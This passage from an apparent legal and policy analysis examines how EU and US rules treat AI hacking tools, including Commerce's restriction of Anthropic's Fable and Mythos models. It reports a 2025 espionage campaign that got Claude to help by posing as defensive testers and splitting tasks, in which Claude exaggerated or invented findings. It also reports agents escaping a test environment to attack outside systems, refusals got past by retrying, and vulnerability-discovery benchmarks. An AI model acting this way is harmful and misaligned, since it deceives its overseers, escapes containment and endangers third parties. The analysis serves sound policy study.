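The comparison is imperfect because distillation produces another model with some of the same skills, not the original weights, though that may be all a rival wants. Even so, the distillation argument supports a much narrower control than the one Commerce imposed. A laboratory that sends millions of systematic questions may be copying the model, but a nurse in Toronto who asks ten questions is not. BIS's own rule on model weights addressed distillation through how it counted training compute, and did not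 treat each answer as an export.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled US technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't give BIS that power. I put more weight on the advisory opinions, because American courts are usually wary of using a bill that has not passed to interpret an older law, and Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. An agency can change its own interpretation, but courts expect it to explain why, and Commerce published no explanation with its letter.

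### Can a model be "technology"?

The department also has to show that Fable and Mythos are the kind of thing it can control. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". Both wordings raise the question of which item the models are needed for, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The firm also found no earlier case in which Commerce treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition since at least 1996 and wasn't meant to refer to AI models.

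Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the problem by treating a model's answers as the technology. The control list already covers some unpublished instructions for building intrusion software. This theory also settles the dispute about release, since the user clearly receives the answer.

But it doesn't fit the letter Lutnick sent. Harvard Law Review objects that he restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help to develop. Answers that nobody has yet asked for are also only potential access, and BIS had said that potential access was not a release.

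To justify a ban on the whole model because some of its answers are dangerous, the department would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep those answers from foreign users. Rozenshtein considers this the factual question on which the two sides disagree. The legal case for a blanket control would depend partly on the demonstration that neither side has published.

### Military intelligence in a few countries, and everyone else

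Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also restricted Canadians, Germans and Japanese. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

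The department could argue that nationality is easy to hide online. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada, so a ban that covered only the listed countries would be easy to evade. The regulation's reference to a risk of diversion, meaning that an item ends up with someone other than its stated customer, supports this argument to some extent. But the same officer could use an American front company, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict Americans. Diversion is a better reason for requiring Anthropic to verify its customers than for barring foreigners with no ties to any intelligence service.

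The other legal ground suits a worldwide control better because it has no list of countries, but it has a procedural weakness. The four House members wrote that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires consultation among agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked whether the department had done this. A secret letter that takes effect the same evening leaves no room for public notice. Commerce could answer that the word "interim" covers emergencies, but a power to act quickly does not obviously allow it to skip the process indefinitely.

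Sanctions law would have avoided some of these problems and raised others. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review notes that the statute authorizing them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

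Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government before Anthropic did. The US company, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed its complaint on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to set the directive aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. It argues that the directive exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

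Commerce ended the directive a week later, and no ruling or dismissal has been reported since. The government can now argue that the case is moot because the court has no order left to set aside. Legion could reply that an agency shouldn't escape review by withdrawing an order once somebody sues, since it could issue the same order again. Courts sometimes accept that argument. A ruling on mootness would still not settle whether a prompt is an export, so the next company to get such a letter may have no precedent to rely on.

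### The November rule on remote use of chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, concerns chips. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt.

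"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly an Nvidia H100, scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but they could run a finished model for many users. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among them.

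The rule gives some support to the critics of the June letter. To stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely, BIS attached the licence to the shipment or transfer of the chip, rather than simply declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements, so the department may be preparing to argue for a broader reading of the old law as well. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

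BIS cited cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among its reasons for the rule, but the rule contains no test of hacking ability. It also does not require a licence for someone abroad to query Fable or GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule deleted the unused list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster confirms. As of December 2026, Commerce therefore has no published control written for frontier models, and a letter is still its quickest way to restrict one.

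### Licensing in practice

Analysts from different political camps concluded from the events of June that the United States now licenses frontier models in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the system de facto and involuntary on 26 June. Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress made the same argument after the White House finished its unpublished testing framework in August. He repeated it in October, so his two pieces count as one opinion.

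Conner concedes that none of the administration's steps creates a licensing system by itself, but argues that together they amount to one. The evidence is the order of events, from 2 June, when the administration disclaimed any licensing power, to July, when it approved GPT-5.6's broad launch.

"Licensing" is in one way too generous a term. A company that wants to export a listed product can read the entry, apply, and learn what BIS considers when it decides. Anthropic had no published standard to meet before its release, and the House members had to ask what it would take to lift the restriction and who would decide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. It also suspects that the real motive was the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic, which began over military uses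 of Claude. Just Security records similar speculation, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. The speculation is hard to test while the evidence is secret, and Amazon's reported warning points to a real security concern, but Commerce could have rebutted the speculation much more easily if it had published a standard.

Anthropic complained that the June directive followed no transparent process set out in law, but it does not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

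Nobody outside the government knows how often Commerce has used this power since, because the letters are confidential. The letter to Anthropic became public because the company announced it and Bloomberg obtained the text. A developer that received a letter about an unreleased model could comply without its customers learning that the model existed.

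## Are scripted tools, classifiers and frontier models treated consistently?

Nearly all of the rules cover a frontier model working as an agent. They differ most on bug finders. In the table, "disputed" means that lawyers can argue either way or that the answer depends on the version of the tool.

| Tool | EU system test | EU model test | US statutory definitions | Executive Order 14409 | Export lists | Named-product letters |
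|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted attack kit | Out | Out | Out | Out | In if sold privately, out if published | Out |
| B. Worm | Out | Out | Disputed | Out | Out | Out |
| C. Bug finder | Disputed | Out | Disputed | Out | Out, disputed if it writes exploits | Out |
| D. Trained classifier | In | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| E. Small open-weight language model | In | Disputed | In | Out | Out | Out |
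| F. Frontier model as an agent | In | In | In | In, probably | Disputed | In for 18 days |

The entries under the executive order are estimates, because the NSA keeps its threshold secret. In the last column, "out" means no publicly known letter has named a tool of that kind. Commerce could still send a letter about any unpublished product.

A difference between two cells is a fault only if two tools do the same job but duties apply to just one, if the same tool changes status between laws for no good reason, or if lighter duties apply to a dangerous tool than to a safe one.

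### Two intrusion detectors with the same rule

The AI Act can treat two security products differently even when they raise identical alarms. Suppose an analyst at one company writes a rule that raises an alarm when an address fails to log in eight times in a minute. At another company, an algorithm builds a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) from a year of log-ins labelled as attacks or honest mistakes, and produces the same rule. The first product falls outside the Act because a person defined the rule, while the second is an AI system because the rule came from data.

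Such a coincidence is quite likely. In Poretschkin's experiment with loan records, the algorithm and the researchers chose the same cut-offs for all three variables that counted late payments, because counts are whole numbers and have few possible cut-offs. The same is true of failed log-ins. For monthly income, which can take almost any value, the algorithm made eight ranges and the researchers made five. The researchers worked by hand but also used the data, studying tables of default rates, moving the cut-offs and checking whether the result improved. The study still classifies their cut-offs as human decisions, so the classification depends on whether a person or a program made the final choice.

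Whether a tool's cut-offs are learned or set by hand can change after the product is finished. According to Poretschkin, a tool keeps the same level of inference if an analyst merges two similar ranges that an algorithm found, but loses its capacity to infer if she replaces the learned cut-offs with her own. Security teams routinely adjust thresholds to reduce false alarms, so on this view changing the settings could take a detector out of the AI Act's scope, provided that nothing else in it had learned from data.

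Australian government agencies would classify the learned detector differently. They also use the OECD's inference test, but *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) finds that they leave out every system that runs on fixed rules, whether experts wrote the rules or an algorithm learned them. Once an engineer exports the learned threshold as an ordinary rule, an Australian agency would not report it as AI. It would probably still count as AI in the EU, for the same reason as the copied spam-filter weights. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which predates the Commission's guidelines, also reads the Act as covering a program that derived its own way of deciding, even if it then applies a fixed method to every input.

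Where a rule came from matters because a learned threshold can produce results that nobody chose. If the year of log-ins included few night-shift workers, for example, the threshold may flag them too often. The AI Act's duties on data quality address this problem, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and a detector that just protects a network is rarely one. For an ordinary detector, the only consequence of using a learned rule instead of a hand-written one is the duty to support AI literacy.

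The legal definition matters more for tools that judge people. A program that learns to score employees as possible thieves can be high-risk, and its provider must then register it in an EU database. A script that scores the same employees with fixed points needs no entry. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public registers in Germany, cites researchers who worry that national registers copying the EU definition would also leave out such scripts. Employees have as much reason to want an explanation for a bad score from a script as for one from a trained model.

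The European Commission's guidelines also treat one kind of prediction in two ways. Paragraph 44 excludes machine learning that predicts traffic on a satellite network in order to allocate bandwidth, while paragraph 35 lists anomaly detection among the learning techniques of AI systems. A satellite company could train a single traffic model, use it to allocate bandwidth, and raise an alarm whenever real traffic departed from the prediction. The definition would then cover the alarm but not the bandwidth software. The Commission excludes the bandwidth software because it performs about as well as established methods. One could instead defend the distinction on the ground that a false accusation of hacking does more harm than a slow connection, but the Commission does not give that reason.

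### Three ways to find the same flaw

A fuzzer, a symbolic solver and a language model tuned to read code could all give a software company the same list of flaws. Under EU rules, a simple fuzzer is not AI, the language model is, and the solver probably is. The argument for including the solver relies on paragraph 39, where the Commission counts medical expert systems as AI. But in paragraph 55 the Commission lists "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as examples of software that cannot handle complexity as AI does. It doesn't explain how to tell the two groups apart, so a solver's vendor has a somewhat better argument for exclusion than paragraph 39 alone would suggest.

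Whether a tool counts as AI makes little difference in the EU, because finding flaws is not a high-risk use. The solver's vendor, unlike the fuzzer's, would have to support AI literacy. For the language model, whoever trained the underlying general-purpose model also has duties, and any reports it drafts may need a machine-readable mark.

The difference is larger under Executive Order 14409, which covers AI models. The NSA could designate a language model that found enough flaws, but not a fuzzer that found more. A fuzzer cannot plan an attack with the flaws it finds, though, so the difference matters less than it seems.

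Export control comes closest to treating scripted tools, classifiers and frontier models alike. The US control list entry 4D004 applies to software that produces or delivers intrusion software. It could cover any of the three if the makers designed the tool to write exploits that defeat protections, but not if the tool only lists flaws. Published exploit-writing tools are outside the rules.

### The classifier and the frontier model under different laws

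The trained classifier is AI under the EU definition and both US statutes, but none of the measures in the table that target hacking ability cover it. This is largely sensible, since a malware filter can make mistakes that affect people but can't break into systems.

The AI Act's treatment of the classifier is harder to explain. The Commission's draft guidelines keep components intended solely for cybersecurity out of the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns that a system outside that category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices that way. On that reading, the same classifier could be free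 of high-risk duties on a power company's server but subject to them inside a Wi-Fi router.

The earlier document may no longer be reliable. It interpreted the AI Act together with the 2014 directive on radio equipment, but the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the 2026 draft guidelines define "safety component" independently of other product laws. The EU also redefined the term in July. A router maker should therefore check the final guidelines before deciding that its intrusion detector needs the full set of high-risk documents.

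Almost every definition covers frontier agents, but the laws count them differently. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, with separate duties for the model's provider and the agent's provider. Neither the EU AI Act nor the draft technical standards defines "agent", and as of early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

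A provider's duties depend on what its agent does. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. For an agent that writes code, runs it and puts it on a server, they list only transparency duties under the AI Act. If the code goes into products, they add the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on product security. Yet running code on other machines is much closer to what an intruder does than screening job applicants is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones.

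Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so they count as one under the EU model test and Executive Order 14409, but the US Commerce Department named them as two products and at first relaxed its restriction on only one. The products differ in their safeguards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* classifies output filters as parts of a system rather than of a model, but the EU's Code of Practice lists them among the ways a provider can reduce a model's risk. In the EU, Anthropic's filters therefore count only towards showing that the risk is acceptable, whereas the US dispute was about the filters themselves.

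### Do heavier duties go to more dangerous tools?

Of the six tools, the frontier model is subject to the most duties and can do the most harm. For the other five, the duties don't consistently match the danger. In the EU, the next-heaviest duties apply to a classifier that scores employees, which can lead to someone losing their job, while the Act imposes no duties on a worm that shuts down a hospital's computers.

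The EU's risk tiers can't be checked against a published measure of risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the legislature and the Commission assigned uses to tiers through an abstract assessment, and no document from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines contains a method for calculating risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under that definition, a tool that rarely works but could black out a city might rank above one that often makes small mistakes, but the Act gives no figures for probability or severity.

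The systemic-risk category has a different problem, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models. Suppose an older model gives a gang a 10% chance of shutting down a hospital, and the newest model gives it 11%. The risk is nearly the same, so it would not count as systemic, even though a one-in-ten chance is alarming. If the newest model gave the gang a 40% chance, the extra 30 points would count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the link to the most advanced models a conceptual error. It argues for comparing levels of risk rather than asking whether a type of risk is unique to the newest models, but notes that even this reading requires a significant increase over older ones.

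The rule does little harm for now, because the best models in 2026 have been much better at hacking than older ones. It would do more harm if open-weight models caught up. The newest model would then add less risk, which would weaken the case for special duties at the time when the most people had access to a dangerous model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A composite system combines parts that a lawyer would classify differently if they were separate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example among attack tools. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

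The group had written a program that connected Anthropic's model, Claude, to ordinary security tools, most of them open source. The group told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate firm, and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but could see less of the rest of the operation, and no other organisation has published an account from the inside.

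Most of the group's own programming went into connecting the parts, and it used little custom malware. Each rule covers a different part of the result:

| Rule | Part it would cover | Effect on a case like this |
|---|---|---|
| EU system test | The whole assembly, because the model decides what the other tools do | Almost none, since breaking into networks is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU model test | Claude alone | Anthropic must assess and reduce the risk of cyber offence |
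| Executive Order 14409, which came later | The model alone, if it passes the threshold | The government can test it early if the developer agrees |
| Export lists | Possibly the connecting program, if somebody exported it from the United States without publishing it | A licence requirement for the exporter, which the group was not |
| Named-product letter | Whatever product Commerce names | Every other user of the model loses access too |

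The only test that covers the whole assembly carries almost no duties. A state that spies on foreign companies could also try to rely on the AI Act's exclusion for national security. The duties that address hacking fall on the model's provider, which saw separate requests that could each have come from an honest tester. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system providers and users know about each other's part. In this case the gap helped the attackers for a while, though Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long.

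If the group had replaced Claude with a long script, the same security tools would have attacked the same targets, but the setup would no longer have counted as an AI system. It would also have been far less capable, because a script cannot read an unfamiliar network and decide what to try next. The definition therefore captures a difference that mattered in this case. But it also covers harmless chatbots, and the EU's further criteria don't separate them from the setup used in the attack.

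Under its draft high-risk guidelines, the Commission would assess linked and agentic AI systems together if their actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox. A vendor could not avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a recruitment tool into separate agents for reading CVs, scoring them and rejecting applicants. The rule would not make the agents in the espionage campaign high-risk, because breaking into a company is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes.

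It can also be unclear who is responsible for a system that combines several components. *Mind The Gap* (2026) gives the example of a company that takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop that runs its commands, and connects it to a live database. A company that builds a system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is a provider of that system, so the paper goes too far in arguing that the Act's separation of providers from deployers "collapses" in such cases. Responsibility is harder to assign when three firms supply the model, the loop and the database connection, and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

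Anthropic's account also helps to answer whether people's part in the campaign was "meaningful" oversight, the test for cyberattacks in California's law on frontier models. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person used those minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in, which was the most important decision. A court that focused on that decision rather than the time spent would probably find the oversight meaningful, and the attack would then fall outside the law's cyberattack category.

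### Burdens on defensive products

The clearest evidence of a burden on defenders comes from the June letter to Anthropic. Earlier that month, the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies with access were using it to find flaws and test their defences, and that the suspension cut this work short. She also warned that a restriction based on nationality would split security teams that rely on foreign staff and slow repairs.

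Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People familiar with the complaint told Axios that it concerned a way to make Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use them to confirm a flaw before repairing it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen the findings and said the prompts were meant for defensive work. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the letter's organiser, thought other companies' models could do the same.

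This supports Anthropic's account of a narrow weakness but doesn't settle the matter, because the government's evidence remains secret. A proof of concept is also useful to an attacker. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that there is a huge difference between understanding a flaw and carrying out an operation with it. His point was reasonable in June but is weaker in December, now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened test network in every run.

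The critics' arguments are also in tension. If other models could do the same work, defenders could switch to them and lost less than the signatories suggested. Both arguments can be partly right, because Fable and Mythos may have been better overall while the disputed technique was common. None of the critics put a figure on the harm, such as the number of late repairs. Many of them work for companies that buy or sell security software. The chief executive of one, Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". This is true of nearly every security rule, so it is more an argument for careful drafting than against having rules.

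Executive Order 14409 places a different burden on companies that build defensive models. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor expects the meaning of "advanced cyber capabilities" to emerge only from the classified process, so a start-up whose model finds security flaws has to ask the government whether the model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service expects that a start-up that asks may face probing questions about the model's architecture, training data and test results. A large developer has staff to answer them, but a start-up may decide not to volunteer.

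Evidence from the EU consists mostly of predictions, because the high-risk duties haven't started. An opinion piece in The Recursive argues that the AI Act creates serious friction for defenders but doesn't measure it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives a better idea of the work involved in complying by applying the Act's high-risk requirements to a trained intrusion detector for cars. The maker disguises identifying details in recorded network traffic, balances the examples of attacks, logs every detection and writes a structured technical description. It also adopts a quality policy, plans how to monitor performance after sale, and shows the driver when the detector is active.

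A careful maker of a safety product would do much of that list anyway, though telling the driver that an AI detector is running has less obvious value. The example also overstates what the Act would demand, because the EU leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law. It illustrates the kind of paperwork involved but gives no hours or costs. For most defensive software the burden should be even lighter, since the exclusion for cybersecurity components removes the most likely route into the high-risk category.

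### Different aims or accidents of wording

Many of the differences follow from each law's purpose. The AI Act's first article lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims. The EU AI Office (2025) described the Act as technology-neutral product safety law in a webinar held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Such a law relies on manufacturers wanting to sell their products lawfully, which people who write worms don't. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods from hostile states, so they need not cover spam filters. The executive order concerns national cyber defence, and the definition in Title 15 of the US Code is used to organise research. Given these different purposes, it makes sense that the laws cover different tools. For example, it is right to regulate a classifier for its effects on employees but leave it out of export controls.

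This defence works for differences between laws but not for differences within one law, where the aim is the same. The two log-in detectors have the same effect on safety and rights, and so do two spam filters that differ only in who chose the numbers.

The history of logistic regression, the method behind the learned spam filter, suggests that chance played a part in its legal treatment. Poretschkin traces that treatment through the drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed statistical methods in an annex. The EU member states' compromise text replaced the annex with recitals that named logistic regression as machine learning. The final Act doesn't mention it, and the 2025 guidelines can be read as excluding it. Industry representatives had repeatedly questioned during the consultation whether it should count as AI. New evidence about the risks of regression doesn't explain these changes,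 because there was none.

*How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, argues that there is no technical point at which arithmetic becomes AI, because a single artificial neuron multiplies, adds and rescales numbers much as a regression does. It says the legal definition therefore creates a regulatory "cliff edge", with heavy burdens on one side and none on the other. The comparison with regression is fair, but the post overstates its case. It claims that the guidelines exclude rule-based expert systems, which paragraph 39 includes. The burdens are also heavy only for uses on the high-risk list, such as scoring employees.

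Some inconsistencies in US law are more clearly accidental. Read literally, the 2019 defence act's definition of AI covers a worm from 2003, though nobody in Congress seems to have wanted that. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, but the order doesn't define AI. A criminal who uses Metasploit breaks the same statute as one who uses a frontier agent, but only the second clearly gets priority. Whether a worm's author does depends on which federal definition the prosecutor picks. Giving AI cases priority makes sense if agents let one person attack many more targets, but then the number of targets would have been a better test than the technique.

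Commerce's letters contain no general wording to apply, so they reflect neither a difference in aims nor an accident of wording. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the administration's interventions in June as a "shadow AI policy" that works company by company without clear rules.

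## Which dangerous tools do AI rules miss, and do other laws catch them?

AI rules can miss a dangerous tool because it contains no AI, its model is too small or too specialised, someone modified the model after its release, or the developer hasn't released it yet. Computer crime law covers attacks regardless of technique, but it usually requires intent and is usually enforced after the harm occurs.

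### Two worms without AI

Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by Federal Reserve economists, describes NotPetya as the most damaging cyberattack in history. NotPetya and WannaCry, which struck a month earlier in May 2017, were both worms that followed fixed rules. They would not count as AI systems in the EU, and they contained no model that a compute threshold could cover.

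Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, explain how WannaCry and NotPetya worked. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years until hackers leaked it in April 2017. WannaCry spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour and hit Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya also used Mimikatz, a French programmer's tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory, so it could reach machines whose owners had fixed the EternalBlue flaw. The attackers, whom US officials identified as Russian military intelligence, planted NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It stopped 17 of the shipping company Maersk's 76 ports.

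The damage estimates are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The usual figure for WannaCry, $4 billion, comes from a model by the risk firm Cyence, but CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) reports that other groups expected hundreds of millions. Cyence then estimated the combined cost of the two attacks at $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Second major cyber attack in two months disrupts businesses around world* (2017). The best-known figure for NotPetya, $10 billion, is a White House assessment. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* calls that figure hyped and puts the harm to Ukraine, the intended target, at no more than $560 million.

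Company accounts give a firmer minimum for NotPetya's cost. Merck lost $870 million, FedEx $400 million, Maersk $250 to $300 million and the snack maker Mondelēz almost $190 million, about $1.7 billion in all. That is less than a fifth of the White House figure, but it leaves out other victims and those four firms' customers. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that customers' losses amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. California's law on frontier models treats $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe, but only if a frontier model contributed to it.

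### How good are small models at finding flaws?

A compute threshold misses little if only large models are dangerous. Several groups tested whether that was true in 2026, after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws. Their results differ mainly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Fort gave them only the function that contained the flaw and an explanation of what the function was for. All eight found the flaw. After a reader objected, Fort also gave six of them the repaired function, three times each, and four of the six reported a flaw in at least two of the three runs. On a subtler flaw, in OpenBSD, only one of the eight models worked out the whole chain of errors. Fort's company, AISLE,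 sells a security system that can run on many models, so it benefits if the choice of model matters little.

The best performer on the repaired function was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b. OpenAI put its training at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. With the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that is

2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So a model can be useful for analysing a serious flaw and still escape the stricter duties.

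Semgrep, a rival vendor, asked the models to search more code. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including three flagships, each examined the whole file eight times, and none reliably found either flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the flaw and its mechanism every time, and the open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight runs. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a similar result for a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which found two of six Mythos-linked flaws when given the right files.

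*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger test also run at AISLE, gave ten small or cheap models the files that contained 95 real flaws and let each model try four times. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. AISLE's own analyser had originally found all 95 flaws, so the set favours this kind of tool. The test included no frontier model for comparison.

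The strongest evidence for a gap between models comes from a test that gave them no hints. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models twelve core Windows components in compiled form, without source code. For each component, a model could take the code apart, run experiments on a virtual machine and write up to three million tokens. A flaw counted only if the model's own program crashed Windows again on a fresh machine and a separate AI judge accepted the explanation.

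| Model | Weights | Flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna (low-cost) | Closed | 4 | $23 |

An attacker may gain little by running DeepSeek for longer, despite its low price. In the last million tokens on each component, it found only two new flaws in total, while GPT-6 Sol found 43. This comparison is by price rather than size because Kim and colleagues don't give the models' training compute.

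Small models therefore do well once they are shown where to look. Attackers can learn where to look from a published repair, and ordinary software can also narrow the search, so the need for this help limits the gap less than it seems to. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes finding memory errors at scale with small models that run on ordinary graphics cards and only rank candidates. Such models fall outside the AI Act's model rules, like the narrow bug-finding model described earlier.

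### Open models after release

The EU's rule on modified models covers only changes that use a large share of the original compute or clearly raise the risk. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to modify the model at all. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few retries got past the refusal.

How much an attacker gains depends on the task. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, cites Anthropic's comparison of the open-weight GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners only four months before GLM 5.3 came out. Yet GLM 5.3 found the fewest flaws of the three open models in the Windows test.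 The two results are compatible if the ability to turn a known flaw into an attack is now easier to copy than the ability to find a new one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, US government tests also show an overall gap, with Chinese models improving at cyber tasks since early 2025 but always staying behind American ones.

So the gap is months for some skills and wider for others. It matters legally because AI rules provide almost no control over a model once it is public.

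### Models inside the company

The most autonomous hacking on record came from agents that their developers were still evaluating. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. At the top level, a system chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods. Only systems inside AI companies have reached that level in finding and proving flaws in real software. In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face and the outside evaluator METR confirmed that OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then attacked several outside systems over days to weeks. Similar events have since involved models from other companies, including Meta.

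These may be a small share of such cases, since outsiders learn of them only if the developer or the victim discloses them. They also show why it is risky for rules to apply only from release. The EU's exclusion for testing may cover such an agent, California's duty to report applies only in narrow circumstances, and Executive Order 14409 lets developers submit unfinished models but doesn't require it.

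### How far do attacks rely on AI?

AI has increased the number of flaws people find. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 100,222 flaws recorded in the public CVE list in 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to searches with AI. Lbath and colleagues can confirm only part of that, because fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool at all.

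Attackers have used only a small part of this supply. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, and KIberblick still gives about 1.4% for November. The share was similar for flaws found with AI, with attacks on 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped research more than attacks.

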